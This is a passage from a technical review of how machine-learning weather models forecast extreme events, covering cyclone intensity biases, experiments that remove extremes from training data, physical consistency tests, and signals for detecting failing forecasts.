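Ciarán alone could not show whether AI models generally forecast winds that are too weak. Dacre, Charlton-Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Northern Hemisphere Midlatitude Cyclone Intensity Biases in Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, therefore tracked all 1,008 midlatitude cyclones that met fixed criteria between October 2023 and March 2024. They made daily ten-day forecasts with seven AI models, including GraphCast, Aurora and AIFS, and compared these forecasts with those from HRES.

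The seven AI models predicted the cyclones' tracks about as well as HRES out to ten days, but all of them forecast peak winds that were too weak, even at short lead times. By day ten, their forecasts of central pressure were also more than 5 hPa too high. HRES had no bias in either wind or pressure.

The AI models started from ERA5 and HRES from its own finer analysis, which may have helped HRES over the first day. That advantage should fade with time, so it hardly explains a pressure bias at day ten. Intensity comparisons used only cyclones that appeared in both the forecast and the analysis, so they left out storms the models did not forecast. HRES and the AI models forecast similar proportions of the cyclones, at 70% and 63–71% respectively.

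An average over a thousand cyclones can hide differences between storms. *Evaluating the forecast skill of machine-learning weather prediction models* (Hewitt, Volonté and colleagues, 2026) examined eight AI models on the six most damaging British windstorms of that winter. The models generally did well when a storm's strongest winds came from a broad airstream, but underestimated them when they came from a smaller feature, such as a sting jet (a narrow stream of air that descends from the storm's cloud). They did worst on Storm Isha, which physics-based models had predicted well. Storm Henk was hard for both kinds of model to predict, and the Met Office's alerts for it were late and inaccurate. Knowing which kind of wind a storm was likely to produce would give a forecaster some idea of when to distrust the AI forecast, which the average bias does not.

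Newer models have reduced the problem but not solved it. *Severe storms in the age of machine learning* (Karmouche, Hewson and Magnusson, 2026) examined forecasts started about two days before the worst winds of two 2025 storms, Éowyn in January and Amy in October. It tested the single-forecast version of AIFS and one member of the ensemble version, which ECMWF trained on a probability score instead of squared error. Both forecast the storms' overall structure correctly but underestimated the peak winds. For Amy, the ensemble member had winds of about 27 m/s, stronger than those in the single forecast.

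Karmouche and colleagues attribute part of the remaining shortfall to the coarser grid of AIFS, which is about 32 km, compared with 9 km for the physics-based model. A finer grid may not be enough, however, since Hewitt and colleagues found that a version of Aurora with a grid of about 10 km predicted extreme winds no better than the coarser models did.

Forecasts may have underestimated Amy's peak wind by more than the measurements show, because the wind disabled a weather station on the Scottish island of Tiree and the recorded peak was probably too low. Another station failed during Éowyn. An automated comparison would use only the remaining readings, which would make a forecast that underestimated the wind look more accurate than it was.

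### London, Paris and Brussels in July 2022

Ensembles let a case study examine how much probability a forecast gave to what happened. Wessel and colleagues looked at noon UTC on 19 July 2022, when London, Paris and Brussels were all hotter than their 1979–2017 records for that month and hour. They compared WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen with the IFS ensemble, all started from operational ECMWF analyses, at lead times from 108 to 12 hours. They checked the forecasts against HRES-fc0 temperatures rather than thermometer readings.

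In London, the three ensembles gave similar forecasts 108 hours ahead. As the day approached, the IFS ensemble narrowed around a temperature that was too low. At both 36 and 12 hours ahead, the actual temperature was above every IFS member. The AI ensembles, particularly WeatherGen, kept substantial probability near the actual value. Forecasters normally expect newer runs to be better, so anyone relying on the raw IFS ensemble would have become more confident in the wrong temperature while hospitals and railways were making their final preparations.

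In Paris, all the ensembles captured the heat, but the AI ensembles converged on the right temperature earlier. In Brussels, the AI ensembles were too hot at first and corrected this later, while the IFS ensemble was too cool at every lead time shown, even after statistical correction. A heat service using the AI forecasts in Brussels would have overestimated the heat at first, which is usually less harmful than underestimating it.

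The London result would be weak evidence by itself. Even a perfect 50-member ensemble has about a 2% chance that every member will be too low. Among a hundred cities, this would happen in about two on an average day, so someone who looked for an example afterwards would find one. London was more than bad luck because every member of the raw IFS ensemble was too low for about two in five heat records over land that year.

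### The February 2026 blizzard

In February 2026 a blizzard left 20 inches of snow in New York's Central Park. In the radio commentary *AI and weather forecasts*, Simon (2026) says that the main American physics-based model, the Global Forecast System, predicted heavy snow several days ahead, while AI models were "less certain". Simon presents the storm as a gray swan and as evidence of AI forecasting's shortcomings.

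His evidence is thin. He does not name an AI model or give the starting data, exact lead time or predicted snowfall. The storm also does not fit the strict meaning of a gray swan, a possible event with no example in the training data. He ranks it as only the ninth biggest snowstorm to hit Manhattan, although some of the bigger ones may be older than the training data.

A "less certain" forecast could still be a good one. If storms like this reach the city only half the time, a 50% chance of heavy snow was the correct ensemble forecast, and scoring it on this storm alone would be an example of the forecaster's dilemma. To judge the claim, a meteorologist would need the archived snowfall forecasts from each model and start time, both for this storm and for storms that stayed out at sea.

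### Why chosen cases give no failure rate

Suppose an AI model and a physics-based model each miss 10% of 200 dangerous storms, and their misses are independent. On average, each model will miss 18 storms that the other catches, and both will miss two. A critic of AI could write a report using only the storms that the AI model alone missed, and an enthusiast could write one using only those that the physics-based model alone missed. Every case in both reports would be accurate, but readers of either one couldn't tell that the models miss storms equally often.

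The choice of events can bias a comparison even when researchers choose them honestly. Pasche and colleagues point out that an event may have become a disaster partly because the operational forecast was poor. Until recently that forecast came from a physics-based model, so a list of famous disasters may be biased against physics-based models. Events that attract attention because an AI forecast failed could bias the comparison against AI models. In a May 2026 talk on their study of record-breaking weather, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) reviewed earlier work, including studies of the 2021 heatwave and winter storm, and found that neither type of model was consistently better. The results often depended on which events the researchers had picked.

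Even an unbiased list of disasters would leave out false alarms. McGovern and colleagues try to compensate by adding "marginal" events to their benchmark, such as spells of at least five days with unremarkable temperatures. On days of severe thunderstorm outbreaks in North America and Australia, the AI models generally outlined the danger area better than HRES, but on days with few or no storm reports, which a list of outbreaks would omit, they tended to forecast too much risk.

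The marginal events still do not show what share of a model's alarms would be false in practice, because the benchmark's designers decide how many to include. A model might catch every extreme day and raise a false alarm on 10% of ordinary ones. In a test with 50 days of each kind, it would give five false alarms, about 9% of all its alarms. A city with six extreme days in a 90-day summer has 700 ordinary days for every 50 extreme ones, so the same model would give 70 false alarms there, or 58% of the total.

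## Experiments that remove extremes from the training data

AI forecasts of Storm Ciarán's winds were too weak, but the case could not show why, since blurring from squared-error training and a shortage of similar storms in the archive could each produce this error. Comparisons over many past records do not settle the cause either, because the models differ in design, training data and sometimes starting state.

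Retraining can show whether a model fails on extreme events because they are rare in its training data or for other reasons. Researchers train one copy of a network on the whole archive and a second on the same archive with one class of events removed, then run both on the same test cases. The copies share a design, a training objective and a grid, so if only the second fails on the removed class, the missing examples are the likely cause. The second copy has to start from random parameters, because a network already trained on those events would retain some of what it learned from them.

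### FourCastNet without strong cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran this experiment on FourCastNet, the early NVIDIA model, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They trained it on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015 and measured a cyclone's strength by its central air pressure, which is lower in stronger storms. For one training set, they removed every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hPa. In ERA5, that pressure roughly corresponds to a Category 3 storm, the lowest category that meteorologists call "major".

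Each training sample is a snapshot of the whole globe, so this rule removed a quarter of the archive, including the weather elsewhere at those times. Losing that much data might itself harm the forecasts, so the researchers made another training set of the same size by removing snapshots at random while keeping all the strong cyclones. Two further sets left out strong cyclones in only one ocean basin. The shares for those two sets are calculated from the study's percentages.

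| Training set | Snapshots left out | Share of the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None | 0% |
| No strong cyclones | Pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics | 25% |
| Random removal | A random selection without strong cyclones | 25% |
| No Western Pacific | Pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical Western Pacific | About 13% |
| No North Atlantic | Pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic | About 2% |

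The team trained five networks on each set, each starting from different random parameters. It tested them on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa in ERA5, roughly Category 5. Each network forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting states, giving 255 forecasts per storm for every training set.

In September 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h in 24 hours. The networks trained on the full data predicted this strengthening about a day late, and Lee's central pressure fell below 970 hPa in almost all of their 255 forecasts, compared with about 960 hPa in ERA5. The networks trained with data removed at random did about as well. In all 255 forecasts from the networks trained without strong cyclones, Lee weakened at first, recovered slowly and stayed above 980 hPa for five days.

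The other storms followed the same pattern. In forecasts started a day before a storm reached 988 hPa, the networks trained without strong cyclones followed its growth for about a day and then almost stopped strengthening it. In forecasts started a day after that point, they weakened the storm back towards the pressures in their training data. No forecast realistically reached the lowest observed pressures. A few reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

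Removing data at random did little harm, so the failure came from the missing storms rather than the smaller training set. However, even the networks trained on the full data consistently underestimated the strength of the Category 5 storms.

### A defect that global scores did not show

The full, random-removal and no-strong-cyclone versions had similar skill on ordinary measures of global and tropical weather, and they did about equally well on Category 1 and 2 cyclones. A weather service that compared them on a standard scorecard would have had no reason to reject the no-strong-cyclone version, even though it failed on every Category 5 storm.

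The small size of a cyclone helps to explain this. A circle with a radius of 500 km covers about 0.15% of the Earth's surface. If the mean squared error inside it were ten times as large as elsewhere, the global mean squared error would rise by about 1.4%, and only on days with such a storm.

A test of cyclone tracks would have missed the defect too. The three versions had similar track errors, as the Supporting Information for the cyclone study shows, because the large-scale winds that steer a cyclone are not rare. An emergency manager could therefore have received a forecast that had a good track but showed only a moderate storm, with nothing in the output to suggest that a Category 5 storm was coming.

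### Strong storms in another ocean

The training set without strong tropical cyclones still contained many pressures below 988 hPa, in storms outside the tropics. These did not help the network predict strong tropical cyclones, probably because the two kinds of storm work differently and the relationship between pressure and wind it learned from midlatitude storms does not hold in hurricanes. Heat released by condensing water drives a tropical cyclone, and its strongest winds blow close to the centre. Midlatitude storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, and can have very low pressure with fairly light winds.

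Strong cyclones in another basin did help the networks forecast strong storms. Networks trained without the strong storms of one basin, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic, still forecast that every test storm in that basin would strengthen, often to well below 970 hPa. They did worse than the networks with full training data, though for three of the 13 Western Pacific storms the results were similar. Sun and colleagues had not expected strong storms in one basin to help with forecasts in another, because the inputs implicitly reveal the location and a network could have learned a separate rule for each ocean.

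The Western Pacific result is stronger evidence than the North Atlantic one. It covers 13 storms, and cyclones in that basin accounted for about half of the snapshots removed from the "no strong cyclones" set. The North Atlantic version was tested on only four storms, and its training data lost so few snapshots that it still included most of the world's strong cyclones.

### Dubai's rain of April 2024

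Dubai Airport recorded 144 mm of rain on 16 April 2024, about a year and a half's worth, according to *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier. In ERA5, the 12-hour total averaged over a 100 km square around the city peaked at 60 mm, compared with a previous high of 33 mm in the AI models' training data.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, found that two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted this storm well. Both forecast a peak of more than 50 mm five days ahead, and GraphCast still forecast more than 40 mm eight days ahead. FuXi got the timing and place right, but its five-day forecast reached only about 25 mm. ECMWF's physics-based model also did well, so the event shows that AI models can predict such a storm, but not that they outperformed the physics-based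 model.

A model could forecast twice the local record in two ways. In extrapolation, it learns from weaker storms near Dubai and continues the relationship beyond them. In what the researchers call translocation, it learns from storms elsewhere that were at least as strong and worked in the same way. The archive had plenty of examples for translocation, with similar storms between 20°N and 50°N producing up to 126 mm in 12 hours. Around Dubai, neither the wind nor the humidity was unprecedented on its own, but their combination, which carried an extraordinary amount of moisture northwards, had no local example.

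Retraining GraphCast from scratch was too expensive, so the team continued training the existing model on modified data. They capped rainfall at 30 mm in 12 hours for all similar storms outside the Dubai area and left the local data unchanged. GraphCast's forecast for Dubai then fell to just over 30 mm, which suggests that it had not relied only on local storms. It still predicted the right wind and pressure pattern, and its global scores over 72 test dates hardly changed.

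This is good evidence that GraphCast's rainfall forecast for Dubai depends on what it learned elsewhere, but weaker evidence that the model cannot extrapolate. The cyclone experiment removed strong storms from the training data, whereas the cap kept them but gave them false rainfall totals. GraphCast was therefore trained on many examples in which the conditions for extreme rain were paired with only 30 mm. Even a model that could extrapolate from weaker storms would have learned a limit from such data.

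The researchers' other argument against extrapolation has a similar weakness. For the five heaviest rainfall events of this type from 2020 to 2023, which peaked at about 90 to 100 mm, GraphCast's five-day forecasts gave only 30 to 60 mm. The model underestimated these events even though its training data included heavier rain. But the researchers chose the events because so much rain fell, and even an ideal mean forecast would be too low for events selected that way. Blurring also contributes to the underestimate. FuXi's forecast for Dubai rose from about 25 mm five days ahead to 44 mm one day ahead, although the event was just as rare in its training data at both lead times.

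Translocation is encouraging for forecasters. The review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) concludes that it may succeed when good analogues exist in other regions. It might also help places with short or patchy records, as Sun and colleagues suggest for parts of Africa. To judge whether a storm is beyond a model's ability, forecasters would need to know whether one of the same kind and strength appears anywhere in the training data.

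### How far the cyclone result applies

Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet, a model from 2022, partly because it took little computation to train. Even so, each of the 25 networks took about a week on four processors, for a total of about 700 processor-days. The researchers expect newer models to share the weakness because those models also learn to predict the next atmospheric state from past examples. They note that one earlier comparison found FourCastNet about as good as newer models at forecasting cyclones.

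FourCastNet's failure may not be typical of AI weather models. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) simulated a Californian storm in an altered climate and compared AI models with a physics-based one. FourCastNet's architecture lost almost the whole effect of the altered climate within 24 hours, and a related architecture did even worse. If other designs extrapolate better, an experiment on FourCastNet would overstate the problem, but establishing this would require the same removal test on those designs.

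The removal method may also exaggerate the failure. Training uses the next two time steps as targets, so the researchers had to remove the two snapshots before each one below 988 hPa, as well as that snapshot itself. This deleted the steps in which storms deepened past 988 hPa but kept those in which storms stalled or weakened just above it. A network that learned this record perfectly would predict that storms stop strengthening near 988 hPa. A real archive also has a strongest storm, but few others come close to it, so the archive contains much less false evidence of a limit.

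A test closer to operational conditions would remove only storms below 970 hPa and check whether the networks could forecast them. This objection applies less to forecasts that started from storms already below 988 hPa, but those forecasts also failed.

ERA5's grid is also too coarse to resolve a cyclone's core. Half of its pressure readings for Category 3 storms are above 987 hPa, while measured pressures are often tens of hPa lower, so some real Category 3 storms stayed in the training set that was meant to exclude them. Only 20 storms met the ERA5 threshold for Category 5 in six years, although five to seven such storms occur each year. One of the 20 was a storm that never existed, which the physics-based model behind ERA5 had produced by mistake. These limitations do not undermine the comparison between training sets, which all use the same data, but a coastal city could not use the experiment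 to estimate how often an operational model would miss a Category 5 hurricane.

The experiment also provides little evidence about current AI ensembles. Sun and colleagues ran an ensemble of 255 forecasts per storm, but each network in it produced only one forecast for each starting state. Newer systems learn to produce a range of outcomes, which might assign some probability to a storm stronger than any in the archive. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that some of these ensembles score well on local records, but they did not remove events from the training data, so those results could reflect translocation, extrapolation or both.

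### Adding simulated extremes

If missing examples cause the failure, supplying them is an obvious remedy. Giving rare events more weight in training can help with those already in the archive, but it can't supply storms that have never happened. Extending the archive would also be inefficient. Jonathan Weare, who co-wrote the cyclone study, argues in Meteorological Technology International that developers need to work out where extra training data would help most.

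One way to produce such data is rare-event sampling with a physics-based model. Suppose a storm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching some extreme strength, and it has to pass two milestones on the way, with a 10% chance at each stage:

$$P = 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

Researchers start 100 simulations, and about ten reach the first milestone. They make ten copies of each, with tiny changes, and continue running them. About ten of these 100 copies reach the second milestone. After one more round, the researchers have about ten extreme storms from 300 partial simulations. Ordinary simulation would need about 10,000 complete runs to produce as many. The method depends on guessing well which runs are heading for the extreme. The ten storms may also come from some of the same earlier simulations, which makes them less varied than ten independent storms.

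An AI weather model could make those guesses with little compute. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) combines an AI emulator with rare-event sampling in PlaSim, a relatively simple climate model. Researchers could then add the resulting extremes to the training data of an AI weather model, which would make better guesses in the next round.

Meteorological Technology International reports that the cyclone study's team is pursuing this approach, called "active learning". It would be useful to a weather service only if it improved forecasts of storms missing from the archive without adding many false alarms. The physics-based simulations also contain errors, which the AI model would learn along with the storms.

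A generative AI model might also create the extremes. When Sun and colleagues published the cyclone study, they knew of no such model that could produce physically realistic weather beyond its training data. A more recent experiment gives some grounds for optimism. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a rainfall generator trained without 96 extreme storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey. StormGen then produced many storms in the excluded range of duration and intensity.

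StormGen had an easier task than FourCastNet. It received the initial rainfall of each excluded storm and an instruction to produce an extreme one, whereas a forecast model must predict, without such an instruction, that a storm will become extreme. The excluded storms were also extreme in their combination of duration and peak intensity. Some may therefore have been new combinations of values within the range of the training data, much as in Dubai.

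Researchers also often propose building physical laws into AI models. Sun and colleagues checked one law that tropical cyclones approximately obey, the balance between the inward push of pressure and the outward forces on rotating air:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV$$

Here $g$ is gravity, $Z$ the height of a surface of constant pressure, $r$ the distance from the storm's centre, $V$ the wind speed around the centre and $f$ a measure of the Earth's rotation at that latitude. The storms in ERA5 satisfy this balance. FourCastNet's forecasts violate it within about 200 km of the centre. The version trained on the full dataset came no closer to balance than the version trained without strong cyclones, so the violation does not explain why only the latter missed the Category 5 storms. Enforcing the balance might make the forecasts more realistic, but it may do little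 to improve forecasts of storms that are missing from the training data.

### Retraining without iconic events

Most developers have no routine way to test for this weakness. In 2026 Shruti Nath, a physicist at the University of Oxford, and her co-authors proposed one. Developers would withhold an agreed set of "iconic" extreme events from training and use them only for testing. The protocol is called AI Retraining Without Iconic Events, or AIRWIE, according to Gizmodo's *AI Is Changing the Way We Predict the Weather*.

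Nath (2026), in *More extreme weather is coming*, suggests the Great Storm of 1987 in southern England and Hurricane Sandy in New York in 2012 as possible choices. Events would be chosen because they broke a record or were highly unusual, for example in their rainfall or track. Choosing them regardless of how well they were forecast would avoid one bias of case studies. The set should also represent the whole world, because the training data are thinnest in regions such as Africa that are highly exposed to extreme weather.

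Meteorologists would first have to agree on the list of events to leave out. Nath told Gizmodo that the community would also have to maintain protocols and safeguards, which she considers difficult while developers are afraid of missing out on the AI boom. Developers of the largest models would also have to pay to train a second copy just for the test. They would probably still release the version trained on all the data, because users wouldn't want an operational model trained without storms like Sandy. A weather service would then have a test result for a similar model, but not for the one it uses.

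The experiments on cyclones and Dubai suggest that removing a single storm from the training data is not enough to test extrapolation. If developers removed Sandy but kept every other strong Atlantic storm, a model might forecast Sandy well through translocation and still fail on a storm stronger than any in the archive. A test of extrapolation would have to remove all comparable storms of the same kind, wherever they occurred. That removes much more data and requires a definition of "the same kind", which the Dubai team had to build from a storm-tracking algorithm.

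A short list would also give only a rough estimate of how often a model fails. Once the list was public, developers could adjust their designs until the models did well on those storms, even without training on them. Keeping some test events secret would not solve this, because developers have to know which events to leave out of the training data.

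## Experiments with altered inputs, and ways to detect a failing forecast

Researchers can test a trained model by altering its starting state in a way whose effects are known from physics, then checking whether the model responds as the atmosphere would. Any weather service that runs the model can change its input this way in minutes or hours, whereas retraining a model to test one weakness can take weeks of computing. The same experiments suggest which signs of failure a forecaster could notice before the weather arrives.

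### Idealised storms in Pangu-Weather

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, asked whether Pangu-Weather had learned atmospheric dynamics or only patterns that keep the average error low. They first built an atmosphere that does not change. The network $N$ would normally turn an average winter state $\bar{x}$ into something slightly different, so they subtracted that drift at every step:

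$$x_{t+1} = N(x_t) - [N(\bar{x}) - \bar{x}] + f$$

With no disturbance and no added heating $f$, the state stays at the average, $\bar{x}$, so anything that develops after the researchers add a disturbance must come from that disturbance. Because average weather is smoother than any single day in the archive, these tests did not resemble the training data.

The effects of each disturbance spread outwards at a realistic pace. Hakim and Masanam had expected them to reach the whole globe at once, because nothing in the training prevents that. A weak low over the tropical Atlantic became a hurricane only if its pressure was at least about 5 hPa below average, and it decayed when they removed all the humidity. In another test, they created a low at mid-height over the North Pacific with no wind around it. Air accelerated towards the low, reached about 10 m/s after three hours, and by six hours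 had turned to blow around it, as the Earth's rotation requires.

These results are encouraging but qualitative, because the researchers did not run a physics-based model on the same tests. Pangu-Weather may also have been a favourable choice. *Results from Idealized Testing of Machine Learning Atmosphere Models* (2026), a master's thesis from Indiana University, reports that most of the AI models tested produced at least one physically unrealistic feature, and that Pangu-Weather and NVIDIA's models seemed to have fewer grid artefacts. In a talk, Hakim (2025) suggested making physical tests a regular part of training and comparing models.

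### Correcting one variable

Another test corrects part of a forecast and checks whether the rest improves. In *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026) let four AI models run freely for 30 days from 1 February 2023, until the forecasts no longer resembled the real weather. For the next 30 days, the researchers replaced the temperature at many heights every six hours with values from a reanalysis. Warm air takes up more space than cold air, so temperature determines the height of each pressure level, and differences in height drive the wind. A model that has learned these links should therefore produce more accurate heights and winds once its temperatures are corrected.

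| Model | Change in wind error near the equator | Change in height error, four latitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | −52% | −66% to −82% |
| Prithvi WxC | −31% | −41% to −68% |
| FourCastNet 2 | −6% | −19% to −40% |
| GraphCast | +9% | −5% to +162% |

The figures are for the 500 hPa level, about 5.5 km up. Aurora and Prithvi WxC, a model from NASA and IBM, used the temperatures well even near the equator, where the link between temperature and wind is weaker.

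When the researchers overwrote temperature at all 37 of GraphCast's levels, the model became unstable and produced a wind of almost 1,900 m/s near the South Pole, more than five times the speed of sound. Leaving out the top 11 levels stopped this, but GraphCast's heights still mostly became worse. The researchers did not establish the cause of the instability, though GraphCast's internal grid has a known weak point at the pole.

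The inserted temperatures were more accurate than the ones they replaced, yet the forecast got worse. Similarly, an improved ECMWF analysis made AIFS forecasts worse in testing. A learned model can depend on its inputs fitting together as they did in its training data, so a better value for one variable does not guarantee a better forecast. But the experiment is much harsher than live use. No weather service overwrites a month-old forecast with values inconsistent with everything around them, and data assimilation exists partly to prevent such mismatches.

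### How fast small errors grow

In the real atmosphere, tiny errors grow extremely fast in thunderstorms and then spread to larger weather systems. This is often called the butterfly effect, and it limits useful forecasts to about two weeks even with almost perfect measurements. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested Pangu-Weather against ICON, a German physics-based model. They ran five forecasts with each model from starting states that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty, and measured how far the winds diverged:

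$$\mathrm{DKE} = \mathrm{var}(u) + \mathrm{var}(v)$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the eastward and northward winds, and the variance is across the five forecasts. After three days, Pangu-Weather's value was about 100,000 times too small. Taken literally, this result would mean that better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely.

This failure matters less for current forecasts because uncertainty about the starting conditions is still large. When the starting differences were as large as that uncertainty, Pangu-Weather's errors grew at nearly the right rate after the first day. Sidik explains in *AI Meets Its Match* that measurement errors are still large enough to make the butterfly effect comparatively unimportant. But the differences shrank during the first day, and after three days ICON's DKE was 1.9 times as large as Pangu-Weather's. Since DKE is a variance, Pangu-Weather's spread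 in wind speed was about 27% too small, and an ensemble made this way would be overconfident.

*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) repeated the test on six AI models, including GraphCast, Aurora and GenCast. None reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed fast early error growth, but it came from numerical noise, and in FourCastNet and NeuralGCM it disappeared when the models ran on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip. NeuralGCM solves the equations of motion for large-scale flow and uses a neural network for smaller processes, so including some physics did not solve the problem.

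Selz and Craig suspected that AI weather models lack the butterfly effect because of their training data. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, tested this with a simple system of equations that has 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables forecast them well but lacked the butterfly effect. Similar networks trained on all the variables at the finest time step showed rapid error growth but had about seven times the forecast error. ERA5 leaves out most fast, small-scale motion, so AI weather models trained on it may forecast well partly because they never learned how quickly errors grow at those scales.

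Pangu-Weather seems to behave in the same way. It has separate networks for steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each network on its own and found that error growth became more realistic as the steps got shorter, while the useful forecast range fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. The one-hour network takes 24 times as many steps as the 24-hour network, so accumulated errors could explain some of this loss. In the simple system, though, networks trained only on the slow variables lacked the butterfly effect even at the shortest step.

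A model can therefore fail a physical test because of the same simplification that makes its forecasts accurate. The tests are still useful for ensembles, whose spread depends on how errors grow. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four models designed to produce ensembles: AIFS-ENS, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and a version of NeuralGCM. For weather systems thousands of kilometres across, the models' spread was close to that of the IFS ensemble after about 12 hours. At around 400 km, three of the models still had realistic spread, but NeuralGCM's started more than ten times too low and remained too low.

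The study by Chen and colleagues and both studies by Selz and Craig used the same starting date, 26 June 2021, chosen for its strong thunderstorms over North America. Their matching results are therefore less independent than if each study had used a different date.

### Starting from a live analysis

A network trained on ERA5 learns how one ERA5 state leads to the next. A live analysis of the same moment differs slightly from ERA5. If it is 1 °C warmer in some layer of the atmosphere, the network cannot distinguish that bias from a real mass of warm air and may change the wind and pressure to match.

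Developers address this by fine-tuning. After training the network on ERA5, they train it for a shorter time on past live analyses, which serve as both the starting states and the targets. The network keeps most of what it learned from four decades of weather and adjusts to the biases of the live system. The adjustment is specific to the analyses used, so a major upgrade to the live system can make it outdated.

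Fine-tuning is not always necessary. When Selz and Craig started Pangu-Weather from ERA5 instead of the live analysis in 2023, the differences were minor, which agrees with the WeatherBench 2 results for 2020. But they studied winds about 9 km up, which ERA5 represents well. A heat-alert service depends on near-surface temperature, which AIFS did forecast less accurately with the new analysis.

The same model name can refer to versions with and without fine-tuning. Selz and Craig's 2026 study used a version of GraphCast fine-tuned on live analyses, while Diggikar and colleagues used one trained only on ERA5. Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026), in *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, used a third version, with a much coarser grid and no fine-tuning. A weather service that reads a result for "GraphCast" needs to check that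 it applies to the version it runs. WeatherBench 2 includes Pangu-Weather and GraphCast forecasts started from both ERA5 and the live analysis, as Biegert and colleagues note, so a service could also compare the two to measure the effect of the starting data in its own region.

### Noisy, missing and falsified observations

*Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (2026) tested five AI models by adding random noise to their starting states. The noise was as large as the normal variation of each variable, far larger than the errors in a real analysis. Aurora and SFNO, a version of FourCastNet, removed much of the noise and then produced realistic weather. Pangu-Weather also reduced the noise but settled into physically unrealistic states. The noise severely disturbed the forecasts from GraphCast and AIFS.

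Aurora's response looks the most robust, but it could make a fault harder to notice. If a corrupted input leads to a plausible map of the wrong weather, a forecaster has no reason to question it, whereas a visibly disturbed forecast from AIFS would attract attention. The test is also weak evidence about real instrument faults, because random noise differs from one grid point to the next, while a faulty satellite can shift values over a whole region in the same direction.

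Missing observations affect forecasts less directly. Data assimilation fills the gaps, so most AI weather models still receive a complete but less accurate starting state.

The growth rates from Selz and Craig's 2023 study give a rough idea of the cost. In ICON, DKE grew by a factor of $e^{1.7}$ per day, so the typical wind error grew by a factor of $e^{0.85}$. If lost observations made the starting error 20% larger, the forecast would lose

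$$\frac{\ln 1.2}{0.85} \approx 0.21 \text{ days}$$

or about five hours of lead time. That is a modest loss on average, but the average hides places where one source provides most of the information, such as around a cyclone far out at sea. Missing data could matter more for a system like ECMWF's prototype AI-DOP, which has no separate assimilation step to fill the gaps.

Research on neural networks in general has found that small input changes chosen to cause harm can produce much larger errors than random changes of the same size. A model that copes well with random noise may therefore still be vulnerable to deliberate tampering. Weather services check observations against nearby readings and a short-range forecast before using them. These checks can catch crude falsifications but are less likely to catch changes that look like ordinary measurement error.

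### What makes a warning signal useful

Tests with altered inputs show how a model can fail, but a forecaster needs to know whether today's forecast is failing. Any warning signal will miss some failures and raise some false alarms. Suppose a forecast fails badly on 20 days out of 1,000, and a signal appears on 80% of those days and on 10% of the others. It will appear on 16 days with a bad failure and 98 without, so only about one signal in seven will be correct. If the service switches to its fallback at every signal, it will usually be replacing a good AI forecast.

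### Ensemble spread

The most familiar signal is the spread of an ensemble. When the members differ widely, any single forecast deserves less trust.

Users can produce an ensemble from an AI model that gives only one forecast by altering its input. Almeida and colleagues did this with FuXi, GraphCast and SFNO, using four methods that each created 50 starting states. They studied the 2022 floods in Pakistan and heatwave in China, and compared results across the globe. Simple random patterns worked about as well as methods designed to find the fastest-growing errors, and the choice of model mattered more than the method. The IFS ensemble and AIFS-ENS still gave better probabilities. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which three ways of altering Pangu-Weather's input all produced too little spread. A service with little computing power could use such an ensemble as a rough guide, but it should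 expect the forecasts to be overconfident.

Spread cannot reveal an error that all the members share. Suppose the members have a standard deviation of 2 °C, and every one of them is also shifted 4 °C too low by the same bias. The spread suggests a typical error of about 2 °C, but the typical error is really about

$$\sqrt{2^2 + 4^2} \approx 4.5\ ^\circ\mathrm{C}$$

The cyclone experiment with FourCastNet produced this kind of failure. The networks trained without strong cyclones all lacked the same examples, and all their forecasts predicted a far too weak Hurricane Lee. A forecaster who looked only at the spread would have had good reason to trust those forecasts.

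### Disagreement with a physics-based model

Comparing an AI forecast with a physics-based one can expose errors that come from the AI model's training. Two days before Storm Ciarán, the physics-based HRES model predicted peak winds about 10 m/s stronger than the AI models did. A forecaster could have inferred from that difference that at least one of the forecasts was badly wrong, but not which one. One storm is not enough to estimate how often this comparison would detect a failing forecast.

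The comparison detects fewer errors when both models often make the same mistake. If two models again each miss 20 of 200 dangerous storms, independently of each other, they disagree on average about 18 storms that the AI model missed and 18 that it forecast correctly. If ten of the missed storms are the same for both models, they disagree about only ten of the AI model's misses.

Both models are likely to miss the same events when they start from the same analysis, because an error in the analysis affects both forecasts. A forecast from another centre's analysis would be a more independent check. The poor forecasts of Storm Henk would also have been hard to detect by comparing the two kinds of model, because neither predicted the storm well. The comparison also takes time, because the forecaster has to wait for the slower physics-based run.

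### Checks on physical balance

Software can check every forecast for values that break physical laws. The simplest checks look for impossible numbers and would have caught the negative rainfall in early versions of AIFS and the 1,900 m/s wind in GraphCast.

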